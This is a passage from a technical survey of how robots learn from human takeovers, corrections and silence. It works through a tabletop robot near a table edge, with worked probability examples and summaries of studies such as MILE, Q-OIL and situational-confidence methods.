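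The result is better evidence that a robot can learn good driving from silence than that it can learn safety. HG-DAgger did at least as well on the measures closest to the tabletop problem. The test also involved only one driver and one corner, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

In simulation, EIL learned fastest by every measure. But the simulated expert judged the car with the same features that EIL used and took over at a fixed threshold, as EIL assumes.

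### How often to step in

Spencer and colleagues also varied the simulated expert's threshold for stepping in, to see how much supervision is best. An expert who stepped in very readily spent a lot of effort and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. An expert who hardly ever stepped in gave the car neither corrections nor examples, and it failed to learn. A threshold between these extremes worked best. They conclude that "less is more" if the expert can be patient.

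That condition is harder to meet with the tabletop robot. In the simulation, waiting too long to take over could at worst leave the car untrained, but at the table it may let the robot fall off. How long the person waits also affects what the robot learns. If one person takes over at 30 centimetres from the edge and another at 10, their robots will learn different boundaries around the same drop.

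It also matters how consistently the person intervenes. In a third experiment, a program learned to drive in a simple racing game, supervised by another program that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then stopped improving. The supervisor was labelling some bad states good and some good ones bad, and more of the same labels couldn't fix that. At the table, if a person takes over at 12 centimetres on Monday but doesn't intervene at 8 centimetres on Tuesday, no single boundary fits both days.

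### Modelling the decision to step in

EIL treats the person as a switch that flips at the boundary. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık replace it with a probability that depends on what the person thinks would happen otherwise. Someone supervising a robot usually can't see its next action, so they compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(V_own − V_expected − c)

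Here V_own is the value of the person's own action, and V_expected is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. Higher values are better, unlike in EIL's scores. The number c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ uses a bell curve to turn the result into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The full model also averages over the actions the person might choose, treating better ones as more likely.

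When c = 1 and taking over avoids a 5% chance of a fall, the results are close to those of the ten-push example. The break-even penalty is still 20. A person with a penalty of 100 expects to lose 5 by doing nothing, so they take over more than 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the same person is 90% sure the robot will turn inward by itself. The expected loss from leaving it alone drops from 5 to 0.5, and the chance of a takeover drops to 31%. A robot that ignored this expectation would treat it as almost impossible for someone with a penalty of 100 to let it pass without taking over. If the person did let it pass, the robot would conclude that they don't much mind a fall.

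MILE therefore trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which chooses its actions and also serves as a model of how the person would act. The other estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Under the noisily rational model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so Korkmaz and Bıyık replace the unknown values with probabilities from the policy. The networks learn from every step, including those without a takeover, and no one has to write a reward function.

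MILE is less suitable for a robot that should work out how bad a fall would be, because it learns a way of acting and not an explicit penalty. The researchers also chose the effort term for each task, with values from 3 to 150, as well as a setting that controls how gradually the probability changes. These choices fix the scale needed to compare a fall with the effort of preventing it, so MILE doesn't learn that scale from the person.

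Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training on 15 attempts, it matched or beat the other methods on every task. Those methods included HG-DAgger and RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions. However, the simulated people decided when to intervene using MILE's own formula, so MILE had the right model of them from the start.

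The test on a real robot arm didn't have this problem. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance, and its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do it. A person supervised three attempts per round and took over with a game controller when necessary. After four rounds (12 attempts), the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods that copy interventions had barely improved.

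Ten people then supervised the same task. They were in control for roughly 30% to 40% of the time, and MILE was better at predicting when they would intervene than either a neural network without its structure or always guessing that they wouldn't. The participants had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, so they had some idea of what to expect. Korkmaz and Bıyık say that their model assumes an accurate idea of the robot and considers only the current moment. It isn't a good fit for a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover on its own.

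Wang and colleagues found that the robot's earlier behavior does influence when people step in. Wang and Fitzgerald compared their own method, which uses the run-up to the intervention, with a version of MILE they had adapted to learn values instead of actions. Their method was more accurate both at inferring the person's goal and at predicting when they would step in. MILE wasn't designed for either test, so the result is better evidence of the run-up's usefulness than of how well MILE trains robots.

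### When silence isn't approval

All of these methods learn something from the person's silence, and the simplest way this goes wrong is that the person isn't watching. Suppose that, when watching the robot pass near the edge, someone who worries about the edge takes over 95% of the time and someone who doesn't takes over 5% of the time. If the person watches every pass, a pass without a takeover is 19 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't worry. If they watch half the passes, it is only about 1.9 times as likely, and if they watch a tenth, 1.1 times. A takeover is 19 times as likely to come from someone who worries, however often they watch, because people take over only when they are watching.

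A robot that can't tell whether anyone is watching should therefore learn much less from silence than from takeovers. EIL does almost the opposite, because it counts every quiet step as one good label and there are many quiet steps. At ten steps a second, if a person looks away for six seconds while the robot drives along the edge, the robot gets 60 good labels, as many as the bad labels from four takeovers.

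Slow reactions have a similar effect, because the robot keeps moving through the danger while the person is still deciding. Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that HG-DAgger isn't suitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. A fast robot on a small table could easily be such a case.

People may also stay quiet because they trust the robot. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot clearing water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reached for each object, the person could step in or leave it alone. Stepping in scored nothing. The team gained 3 points if the robot moved the glass successfully and lost 9 if it broke the glass, so letting it try made sense only for someone who thought it had at least a 75% chance of success. Dropping a bottle lost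 no points, so even a person with hardly any trust in the robot could let it carry the bottles.

Chen and colleagues built a model of how trust grows and used it to plan the order in which a robot moved objects. The robot moved the bottles first and the glass later, and people intervened less than with a robot that went straight for the glass. Breaking the glass would have lost 9 points either way. People stayed silent later because they had come to think the robot wouldn't drop a glass, so it would have been wrong for the robot to infer that they didn't mind broken glass. In a version where the robot was likely to fail with the glass, the plan sometimes included a deliberate failure with a bottle, so that an overtrusting person would step in when the robot moved the glass.

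Trust doesn't always lead to fewer corrections, so the robot can't assume that a person who has seen it do well will correct it less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to a competent robot.

The person may also stay quiet because they don't know about the hazard. Someone sitting at one end of a long table can judge the near edge well, but a stack of boxes may hide the far one. They take over at the near edge and stay quiet while the robot drives just as close to the far edge. If the robot has one feature for all edges, the quiet passes weaken what it learned from the takeovers. If it has a separate feature for each edge, it learns that the far edge is safe.

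The headset that Jiang and colleagues used shows the operator the arm's next second and a half of motion. When the operator hands back control, the system counts the displayed motion as accepted. This makes silence somewhat more informative, because the operator has at least had the chance to object to the plan. But the display shows only where the arm will go, so an operator who doesn't know that a table leaf is loose will accept a path in which the arm leans on it.

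## How people actually intervene

Every method so far depends on a theory of when people step in. The ten-push calculation assumes they weigh the risk of a fall against the effort of a push, and EIL assumes they take over once the robot leaves the good-enough region. Researchers who have recorded people supervising robots find that impatience, poor estimates of risk and slow reactions also affect when people intervene.

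### Stalled robots

In *Q-OIL*, eight people familiar with operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched it through two camera views and could take over with a hand controller. The study recorded about 2,000 attempts.

The researchers trained a separate reference controller for each task so they could judge what the robot was doing when people stepped in. The controller assigned a value to every action in every situation. Only success earned a reward, and later success earned less, so an action's value depended on how soon the robot could still succeed. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, an action that can lead to success in 50 steps has a value of 0.61, and one that needs 60 steps has a value of 0.55.

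By this measure, the robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that the value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People seemed to be reacting to a lack of progress rather than to a single bad move.

A rule based on recent progress predicted interventions better than one based on the current action, though neither did well. On held-out data, the progress rule caught 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were interventions. The figures for the current-action rule were 45% and 11%. The instructions may explain part of the result, because they told participants to step in when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress.

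A cautious tabletop robot might slow down near the edge, and a person might then take over because they are worried about a fall or because they are impatient. Suppose a worried person takes over on 95% of these slow passes and an impatient person on 90%. Ten takeovers in a row then favour worry over impatience by only 1.7 to 1. The person's next action is more informative. An impatient person will probably drive the robot onward along the edge, while a worried one will steer it inward. An emergency stop is also hard to explain by impatience, because it lengthens the delay.

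### Corrections that barely beat the robot

*Q-OIL* used the same values to evaluate people's corrections, comparing the person's action at each step with the robot's action in the same situation. The person's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. On average, an action chosen during an intervention implied a path to success about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from success than when the person took over.

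These figures may understate how well people prevent accidents. Each action is valued as if the reference controller took over immediately afterwards. A move towards the edge therefore lowers the score only slightly if that controller could still turn back in time, even if the learning robot would have driven off. The scores also reward speed, so a person who chose a slow, careful route would lose points. A person may also lose points for doing the task differently from the reference controller, such as by grasping an object from the other side.

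Even so, the numbers are a reason for caution about any method that treats each correction as reliable. If pushes at the table pointed the right way 70% of the time, a method that permanently rules out answers after each push would still have the right one after seven pushes only 8% of the time. *Q-OIL* itself treats interventions as suggestions. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions people took, which encourages the robot to explore them, but it still measures progress by the original task reward.

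### Difficult places and demanding supervisors

An earlier paper fits the finding about stalled progress. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) let people watch a simulated arm through a web browser and take control with a smartphone. Their learning method is based on the intuition that people step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. A bottleneck is a place where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress, such as the slot of a coffee machine where the arm has to insert a pod.

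On the table, a narrow gap between a vase and the edge would be a bottleneck. People might intervene there often because the robot keeps getting stuck, and a robot with a feature for closeness to the edge would mistakenly attribute those interventions to the edge. Mandlekar and colleagues contrast bottlenecks with ordinary driving, where many different actions keep a car on the road. Many actions also work along an open stretch of the table's edge, so worry about a fall explains a nudge there better than difficulty does.

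The number of interventions also depends on who is supervising. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the supervisors. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. One experienced supervisor intervened for efficiency and later thought the robot might have recovered "if I had been more patient". In one tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help.

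Only five of the participants were experienced, and nothing in the tunnels was dangerous to people. But if novices behave the same way at the table, a beginner will intervene earlier, and perhaps more often, than an expert who thinks a fall would be just as bad.

As noted earlier, people correct capable robots too readily and poor ones too rarely. Wang and colleagues found this by having 60 people supervise a real robot arm whose own plan would have succeeded on either 25% or 75% of attempts. With the worse robot, people missed 11% of the necessary corrections and made unnecessary ones on 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the better robot, they missed 3% and made unnecessary corrections on 10%. The researchers suggest that people give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt but react to any sign that a good one is performing worse. A tabletop robot that improves might therefore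 get more pushes for the same small deviation and wrongly infer that a fall has become more serious.

### Misjudged risk

The penalty formula should use the person's own estimate of how much a push lowers the chance of a fall. Suppose the person thinks the reduction is 0.05 when it is actually 0.005. If the effort of a push is 1, they will think a push is worthwhile at any penalty above 20. A robot that uses the true figure will put the break-even point at 200, so it infers a penalty ten times too large.

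More pushes don't correct this error. If the person's penalty is 100, they push on 98% of passes because they believe the risk is high. By the robot's figures, someone with a penalty of 100 would push only 38% of the time, while someone with a penalty of 1,000 would push 98%. After ten pushes in a row, the robot favours the wrong penalty of 1,000 over the correct one by about 14,000 to 1. Giving the robot better sensors could make the error worse, since a more accurate estimate of the risk may be further from what the person believes.

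Underestimating the reduction is the more dangerous mistake. If the person thinks it is 0.005 when it is really 0.05, they push on only 38% of passes even though their penalty is 100. The robot then infers a penalty of about 10 and may start taking risks that the person would not accept if they understood them.

In Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, the robot's model of people includes errors of this kind. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both probabilities and rewards before choosing. For losses, the felt probability is

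w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the true probability and δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion, and lower values make people overweight small probabilities. With δ = 0.7, a 5% chance feels like 11%, a 0.5% chance like 2.4%, and a 0.05% chance like 0.49%. The model also distorts rewards, and it can give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

In the first study, 30 people answered questions online about driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The researchers set the amounts so that stopping was the better choice when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, and accelerating was better when the chance was 5%. Most people chose to stop in both cases. At 95%, the noisily rational model and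 the prospect-theory model predicted people's choices about equally well. At 5%, the prospect-theory model was much more accurate.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower, and ten people working with a real robot arm built it in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it was less likely to reach for the cup its partner wanted, and the pair finished sooner.

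Giving up one point on average for a guaranteed result is at most a small mistake. When one option at the traffic light was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time. The distortion therefore matters most when the options are close. A robot also learns the most about the size of a penalty from these close choices. When the penalty is large, they involve small risks, which the formula exaggerates most. For example, if a push removes a 0.5% chance of a fall that feels like 2.4%, someone with a penalty of 100 will push about 80% of the time instead of 38%. A robot that assumes the person perceives the risk as 0.5% will infer a penalty of about 480.

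The prospect-theory model could correct for this, but it has more parameters to estimate, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it may overfit when data are scarce. The robot also has to know the real rewards and probabilities. The researchers set both in their studies, but at the table the robot is still trying to learn the reward.

### Late reactions and short sight

People also tend to step in late. In Wang and colleagues' study of correction timing, only 6.5% of first corrections came before the robot had completed 70% of its planned motion. This may be partly because people couldn't tell that the arm had chosen the wrong hole until it was almost there. It is easier to tell early that a robot is heading for a table edge, but a person may still wait to see whether it will turn.

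A fixed reaction time causes larger errors at higher speeds. Suppose a person decides to take over when the robot is 20 centimetres from the edge, but needs half a second to act. At 10 centimetres per second, the takeover comes at 15 centimetres, and at 30 centimetres per second it comes at 5. A robot that ignores the delay will conclude that the person is happy for it to drive closer to the edge at higher speeds. A robot that allows for a delay could work out both its length and the intended distance by comparing the two takeovers. But this works only if the person decides at the same distance each time, and a sensible person would probably decide farther from the edge when the robot is moving fast.

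In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) instead learn each person's habits. They had 34 people use a steering wheel to correct a series of recorded drives in a simulator. A planning program had already worked out the right steering for each moment. A neural network used the differences between each person's steering and the planner's to learn a few numbers that described the person's style, then used those numbers to adjust the person's steering. This improved the corrections by 63%. In a separate test with simulated teachers, the learned numbers distinguished teachers who reacted late from those who reacted early, and teachers who steered too much from those who steered too little.

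The method needs practice tasks with known right answers. At the table, the designers could mark a line with tape, ask the person to keep the robot behind it, and measure how late the person reacts. Schrum and colleagues assume that people correct in a predictable way across tasks. This assumption may not hold if the person is relaxed about a strip of tape but nervous about a real drop.

Short-sightedness is a different problem, because the person hasn't yet considered what will happen. Suppose they think only two seconds ahead, and the robot is 40 centimetres from an edge and moving towards it at 10 centimetres per second. It won't reach the edge for another four seconds, so they do nothing, however much they would hate a fall. A robot that assumes they have considered its whole path will take their inaction as approval.

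### Measuring how reliable a person is

The robot could treat all these errors as noise and adjust the rationality parameter β to match. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this for demonstrations, emergency stops and comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two trajectories. The researchers first tell the person which reward function to pursue and record the feedback. Since the reward function is known, the robot can choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. It fits a separate β for each kind of feedback, because a person may be very reliable at comparing two routes but quite erratic with a joystick.

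In simulated grid worlds, fitting β worked much better than setting it to 1 when the simulated people were erratic, and almost as well as knowing the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because the robot then treated people's mistakes as deliberate choices.

The earlier example of nine pushes and one miss shows why. With β = 1, the single miss almost ruled out a penalty of 1,000. With β = 0.1, the robot's model would allow for an occasional miss and give that penalty a probability of 55%.

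Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low if the robot can't measure β. At the table, a low guess can also lead to errors. With β = 0.1, the model predicts that someone with a penalty of 100 will push only 60% of the time. If a reliable person with that penalty pushes ten times in ten passes, the robot will assign 99% probability to a penalty of 1,000. This error at least makes the robot more cautious, but it could also leave cups near the edge uncollected.

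The evidence from real people is thin. Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The study with people didn't include emergency stops, and neither part of the research tested pushes on a real robot.

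Fitting β also can't correct every kind of error. In simulations with demonstrations, it helped when people were short-sighted, although a robot with an exact model of their short-sightedness did even better. It didn't help when people were too optimistic about what would happen. The misjudged risk at the table is probably similar. Lowering β allows for a person who sometimes pushes too much and sometimes too little, but someone who underestimates the risk of a fall always errs in the same direction.

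### When irrationality helps

A robot can learn more from irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour. At the usual risk of 0.05, a perfectly rational person pushes on every pass whether their penalty is 100 or 1,000. An erratic person with β = 0.1 pushes on about 60% of passes if the penalty is 100 and 99% if it is 1,000. If the robot knows that β is 0.1, ten passes are usually enough to distinguish the two penalties.

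In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect with many kinds of bias. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, overconfident about their control over events, or biased in other ways, and gave the robot the correct model of each. In small random decision problems, every bias but one made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength and there was enough data.

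In one example, researchers simulated drivers merging into traffic and tested four reward functions. When the drivers planned seven steps ahead, all four reward functions led to similar driving, so the robot learned almost nothing about which one was correct. When they planned only three steps ahead, drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged normally. The robot could then learn roughly half of what there was to know about the reward function.

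The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Suppose the erratic person at the table has a penalty of 100 and pushes on six passes out of ten. A robot that assumes β = 1 will infer a penalty of about 28. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

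The robot's model of a person's biases doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a robot with the wrong model of short-sightedness did better than one with none. But each simulated person had only one known bias, whereas a real person may be impatient, slow to react and wrong about the risk at the same time.

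The one bias that never helped was a version of prospect theory in which the person feels losses on a logarithmic scale, so a penalty of 100 feels like 4.6 and a penalty of 1,000 like 6.9. If people feel large losses this way, their behaviour will differ much less between a bad fall and a catastrophic one, even when the robot understands the bias perfectly.

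## When the robot cannot represent what the person cares about

So far, the tabletop robot has usually been able to measure how close it is to the edge. Suppose instead that its designers gave it only two features, its speed and its distance from the person. The person sits at the near side of the table. Whenever the robot drives along the far edge, they reach over and pull it inward, which also brings it closer to them.

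With the usual update and α = 0.5, a pull that moves the robot from 0.8 to 0.5 metres away from the person changes the weight on distance from 0 to −0.15. The robot is now penalised for being far from the person, so it stays further from the far edge. The person stops pulling, and the robot seems to have learned what they wanted.

The robot then goes to fetch a cup from the near side. Under the new weight, the best route is along the near edge, as close to the person as possible. If the robot later carries hot coffee through the kitchen, the same weight will make it pass close to the person. If the person pushes it 0.3 metres away from the near edge, the weight goes back to 0 and the robot returns to the far edge. The person could repeatedly correct the robot at both edges without teaching it anything lasting.

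Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe much the same mistake. A person pushes a robot's arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to move the arm closer to the table.

### Checking whether any explanation fits

A robot that only compares hypotheses can find the best one but can't tell whether it is any good. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds a check for this, called situational confidence, which gives the rationality parameter β a second meaning. A low β usually describes an erratic person, but it can also describe someone who carefully pursues a goal the robot can't represent, because that person will look erratic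 under every hypothesis the robot has.

The robot therefore estimates β together with the weights θ. After an intervention u_H, it updates its joint belief b:

b′(θ, β) = P(u_H | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(u_H | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′)

The sum runs over every combination of weights and β. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, the robot concludes that none of its hypotheses fits.

Suppose the robot considers two possible wishes, "come closer" and "keep away", and two values of β, 0 and 5. It starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. A push in the direction the person wants scores 1 point higher than the opposite push, so a person with β = 5 pushes that way 99.3% of the time. The person pulls the robot inward four times at the far edge, then pushes it inward once at the near edge.

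| Hypothesis | After four pulls at the far edge | After one more push at the near edge |
|---|---|---|
| Come closer, β = 5 | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| Keep away, β = 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Come closer, β = 0 | 5.7% | 45.3% |
| Keep away, β = 0 | 5.7% | 45.3% |

After four pulls, the robot wrongly assigns a high probability to "come closer". The fifth correction, a push, contradicts that wish, and the four pulls had already ruled out a reliable person who wants the robot to keep away. The most probable β is now 0 under both wishes, so the robot can detect that its model is missing something. Safe MPC Alignment can also report that nothing fits, but only after it has reached its maximum number of corrections.

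Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale, so this comparison requires fixing the overall size of the weights. β then also reflects how strongly the person cares, so someone with a mild preference about speed can look much like someone whose concern the robot can't represent.

Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to low confidence. A robot that shares a task with a person could stop and ask what they meant. One that works alone near a person could ignore the push and carry on. At the edge of a table, carrying on is the worst choice because the controller would pull the robot back to the route that alarmed the person. Low confidence means the robot doesn't know what is wrong, which is a reason to stop.

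### Judging a single push

The full update is too slow for a moving arm with many possible weights. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the push alone, by asking how efficient it was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u_H is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. If the person could have had the same effect on the known features with much less force, they were probably trying to change something else.

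Suppose the person pushes the robot straight inward with 5 newtons while sitting 60° from the direction of the push. A push of 2.5 newtons directly towards them would have brought the robot just as close to them. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β̂ is about 0.05. If they sit only 10° from the direction of the push, β̂ is about 1.3. The person fears the edge equally in both cases, but the robot is much more likely to detect that it can't explain the push when the angle is 60°.

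The formula also has a safety drawback. It makes the robot more likely to disregard a panicked shove than a gentle nudge, because doubling the force at the same angle reduces β̂ to a quarter.

The robot then multiplies the usual change in its weights by the probability that its features can explain the push. If that probability is 0.1, the first pull in the example changes the weight on distance by −0.015 instead of −0.15. To find out which values of β̂ go with which kind of push, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each deliberately correct a JACO2 arm. They calculated β̂ as if the robot knew different subsets of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot didn't know still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong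 preferences.

Another 12 people corrected the arm while it learned. The arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it had no feature that represented the mistake. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β finished closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less as it learned. When the robots had the feature, they did not differ significantly.

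Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find it significantly better at understanding what they wanted or doing the task their way. That makes sense, because ignoring a misleading push doesn't teach the robot the missing feature. At the table, ignoring the push would stop the robot from crowding the person, but the robot would be just as likely to drive off.

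### When the wrong feature fits

Bobu and colleagues also tested situational confidence on complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

The method worked as intended in two cases. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct hypothesis. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, β was low under every hypothesis.

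The researchers then repeated the second test from a different starting position. Some people's paths now also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature rewarded lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could look poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations together, it reached the right answer.

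The laptop mistake illustrates what Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, which is that the robot may explain the input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and treat the rest as noise. Adding features makes this more likely, since a larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain something that fits a few corrections by accident. The remedy is more data, and more varied data. In the table example, one push at the near edge exposed the wrong belief, which forty more pulls at the far edge would only have strengthened.

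The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. β may be low because the person pushes late and clumsily, even if the robot already has a good edge feature. Asking for a new feature would then waste the person's time.

### Planning with uncertain weights

A robot can also have the right feature but be unsure of its weight. The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley use keeps a margin of error for each weight, which the robot can use to plan cautiously. The robot scores each route with its best estimate of the weights and with weights one standard deviation to either side, then chooses the route whose worst score is highest.

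Suppose the tabletop robot now has an edge feature, with an estimated weight of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The edge route has a closeness of 0.9, while the inner route has a closeness of 0.3 and loses 0.2 points for its extra length. With the best estimate, the edge route scores −0.09 and the inner route −0.23, so an ordinary planner takes the edge route. But the weight could be −0.6, one standard deviation lower, in which case the edge route scores −0.54 and the inner route −0.38. The cautious robot therefore takes the inner route, although it has little evidence that the person minds the edge.

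In Losey and O'Malley's example, a person pushes an arm carrying coffee away from a laptop, and the push also moves it away from a nearby table. The robot becomes confident about the laptop but not about the table. It avoids both once nobody is there to correct it.

This caution depends on how the designers defined the feature, because the planner treats low values of an uncertain feature as safe. A robot that is unsure how much weight to give a feature will keep away from the person if the feature measures closeness to them, but will move closer if it measures distance from them.

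While the person is still available to correct it, the robot can seek out situations that involve the features it is unsure of. In simulations with 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position, a robot that chose its own practice situations learned faster than one using the ordinary update. So did a robot that tracked uncertainty but practised in random situations. Losey and O'Malley didn't test this with people. A robot practising this way at the table would move towards the edge to provoke a correction, so it would be better to practise in a virtual scene.

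None of this helps if the edge feature is missing, because the robot then has no edge weight to be unsure of. The filter can even make the problem harder to see. Its uncertainty shrinks by an amount that is fixed before the person gives the correction, so a push that makes no sense reduces the uncertainty as much as one that fits. The robot from the start of this section would grow steadily more certain about how far it should stay from the person.

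### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests feature traces when β is low. To give a trace, the person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For example, to teach closeness to the edge, the person starts at the edge and moves the robot inward.

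A small neural network learns the feature from comparisons within each trace, where every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. It also learns to give all the starting points about the same value, and likewise all the end points. Ten traces of 11 states each provide 550 comparisons within traces and 90 between them, so a few minutes of guiding can produce a useful amount of data. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then updates that weight using the push it couldn't explain earlier.

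On a real arm, an expert recorded 20 traces for each of four simpler features, such as distance from a laptop, and 40 for each of two harder ones. The traces need to cover different parts of the space, so someone teaching the edge should probably start from all four sides. The designers still had to choose the network's inputs. When trained on positions and orientations together, the network picked up accidental patterns, so they used one or the other for each feature.

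Bobu and colleagues report that teaching the feature directly took much less human input than learning from full demonstrations, and that the resulting reward function worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies the same approach before any demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them.

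Two problems remain in the table example. Each trace has to begin with the robot at the edge, where the danger is greatest. The learned feature also runs from 0 to 1 whether a fall would scratch the robot or destroy it, so the traces don't show how bad a fall would be.

### A feature in the wrong place

The robot may already have the feature it seems to be missing. Suppose it learned to recognise a table's edge from traces, and then somebody moved the table 30 centimetres. Its edge feature still responds to the old position, so it can't explain a push at the new edge. If the robot asks for more traces, it will end up with two edge features, one of them wrong.

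*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether the robot lacks a feature the person cares about. The robot shifts both the planned path and the corrected path back by the distance the object moved, then checks whether any existing feature would have explained the person's correction at the object's old position. If one does, the robot moves that feature to the object's new position. If none does, it asks the person to teach a new one.

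They demonstrated this on a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. After the laptop moved, both features were zero along the planned path and the corrected one, so the robot could not link the push to either object. When the robot shifted the paths back, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero, so the robot could link the push to the laptop.

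This diagnosis needs no input beyond the original push. But it assumes that each push is about one feature, and it works best when the robot knows which object moved. One demonstration with two objects is limited evidence that it would work in a cluttered room.

### Learning without a list of features

Another option is to learn without a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, trains three small neural networks to score the robot's states directly. For each correction, the networks learn to score the corrected motion above both the robot's original motion and slightly altered versions of the correction. The comparison with altered versions assumes that the person showed close to the best way of doing that part of the task, which is rarely true when the correction is a hurried rescue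 at the edge.

Fifteen people used this method to teach a real robot arm one of three tasks, giving it two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings of its attempts. Teaching took about 10 minutes, and participants rated the robot a better learner than robots using three other methods that also start without features.

Mehta and Losey then compared their method with feature-based ones, using simulated people and a real robot arm. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. The robot that learned new features from traces also received ten traces for every missing feature.

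When the robot had every feature, Mehta and Losey's method did no better than the feature-based methods and was sometimes worse. When one feature was missing, it beat both on two of the three tasks. On the third, it beat the method with traces but not the one that assumed its features were complete. With no features, it beat both on every task.

Mehta and Losey tested the robot on the task it had just learned, while Bobu and colleagues were also concerned with situations far from the training data. This difference may explain why the result here seems to conflict with the earlier finding that teaching features works better than learning a reward directly. Performance in unfamiliar situations matters more for safety, because a robot that has learned to avoid one stretch of one edge can still fall off elsewhere. Twenty inputs may also be a lot to ask of a person if most of them require the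 robot to approach the edge again.

### Moving the table or naming the edge

At the far edge of the table, every inward pull also brings the robot closer to the person, so pulling harder or more often can't show whether the person cares about the robot's distance from the edge or its distance from them. Changing the surroundings can separate these explanations. Suppose the robot replays the same route while the person slides the table outward beneath it until the route looks safe. The robot's distance from the person hasn't changed, so only the edge can explain why the person moved the table.

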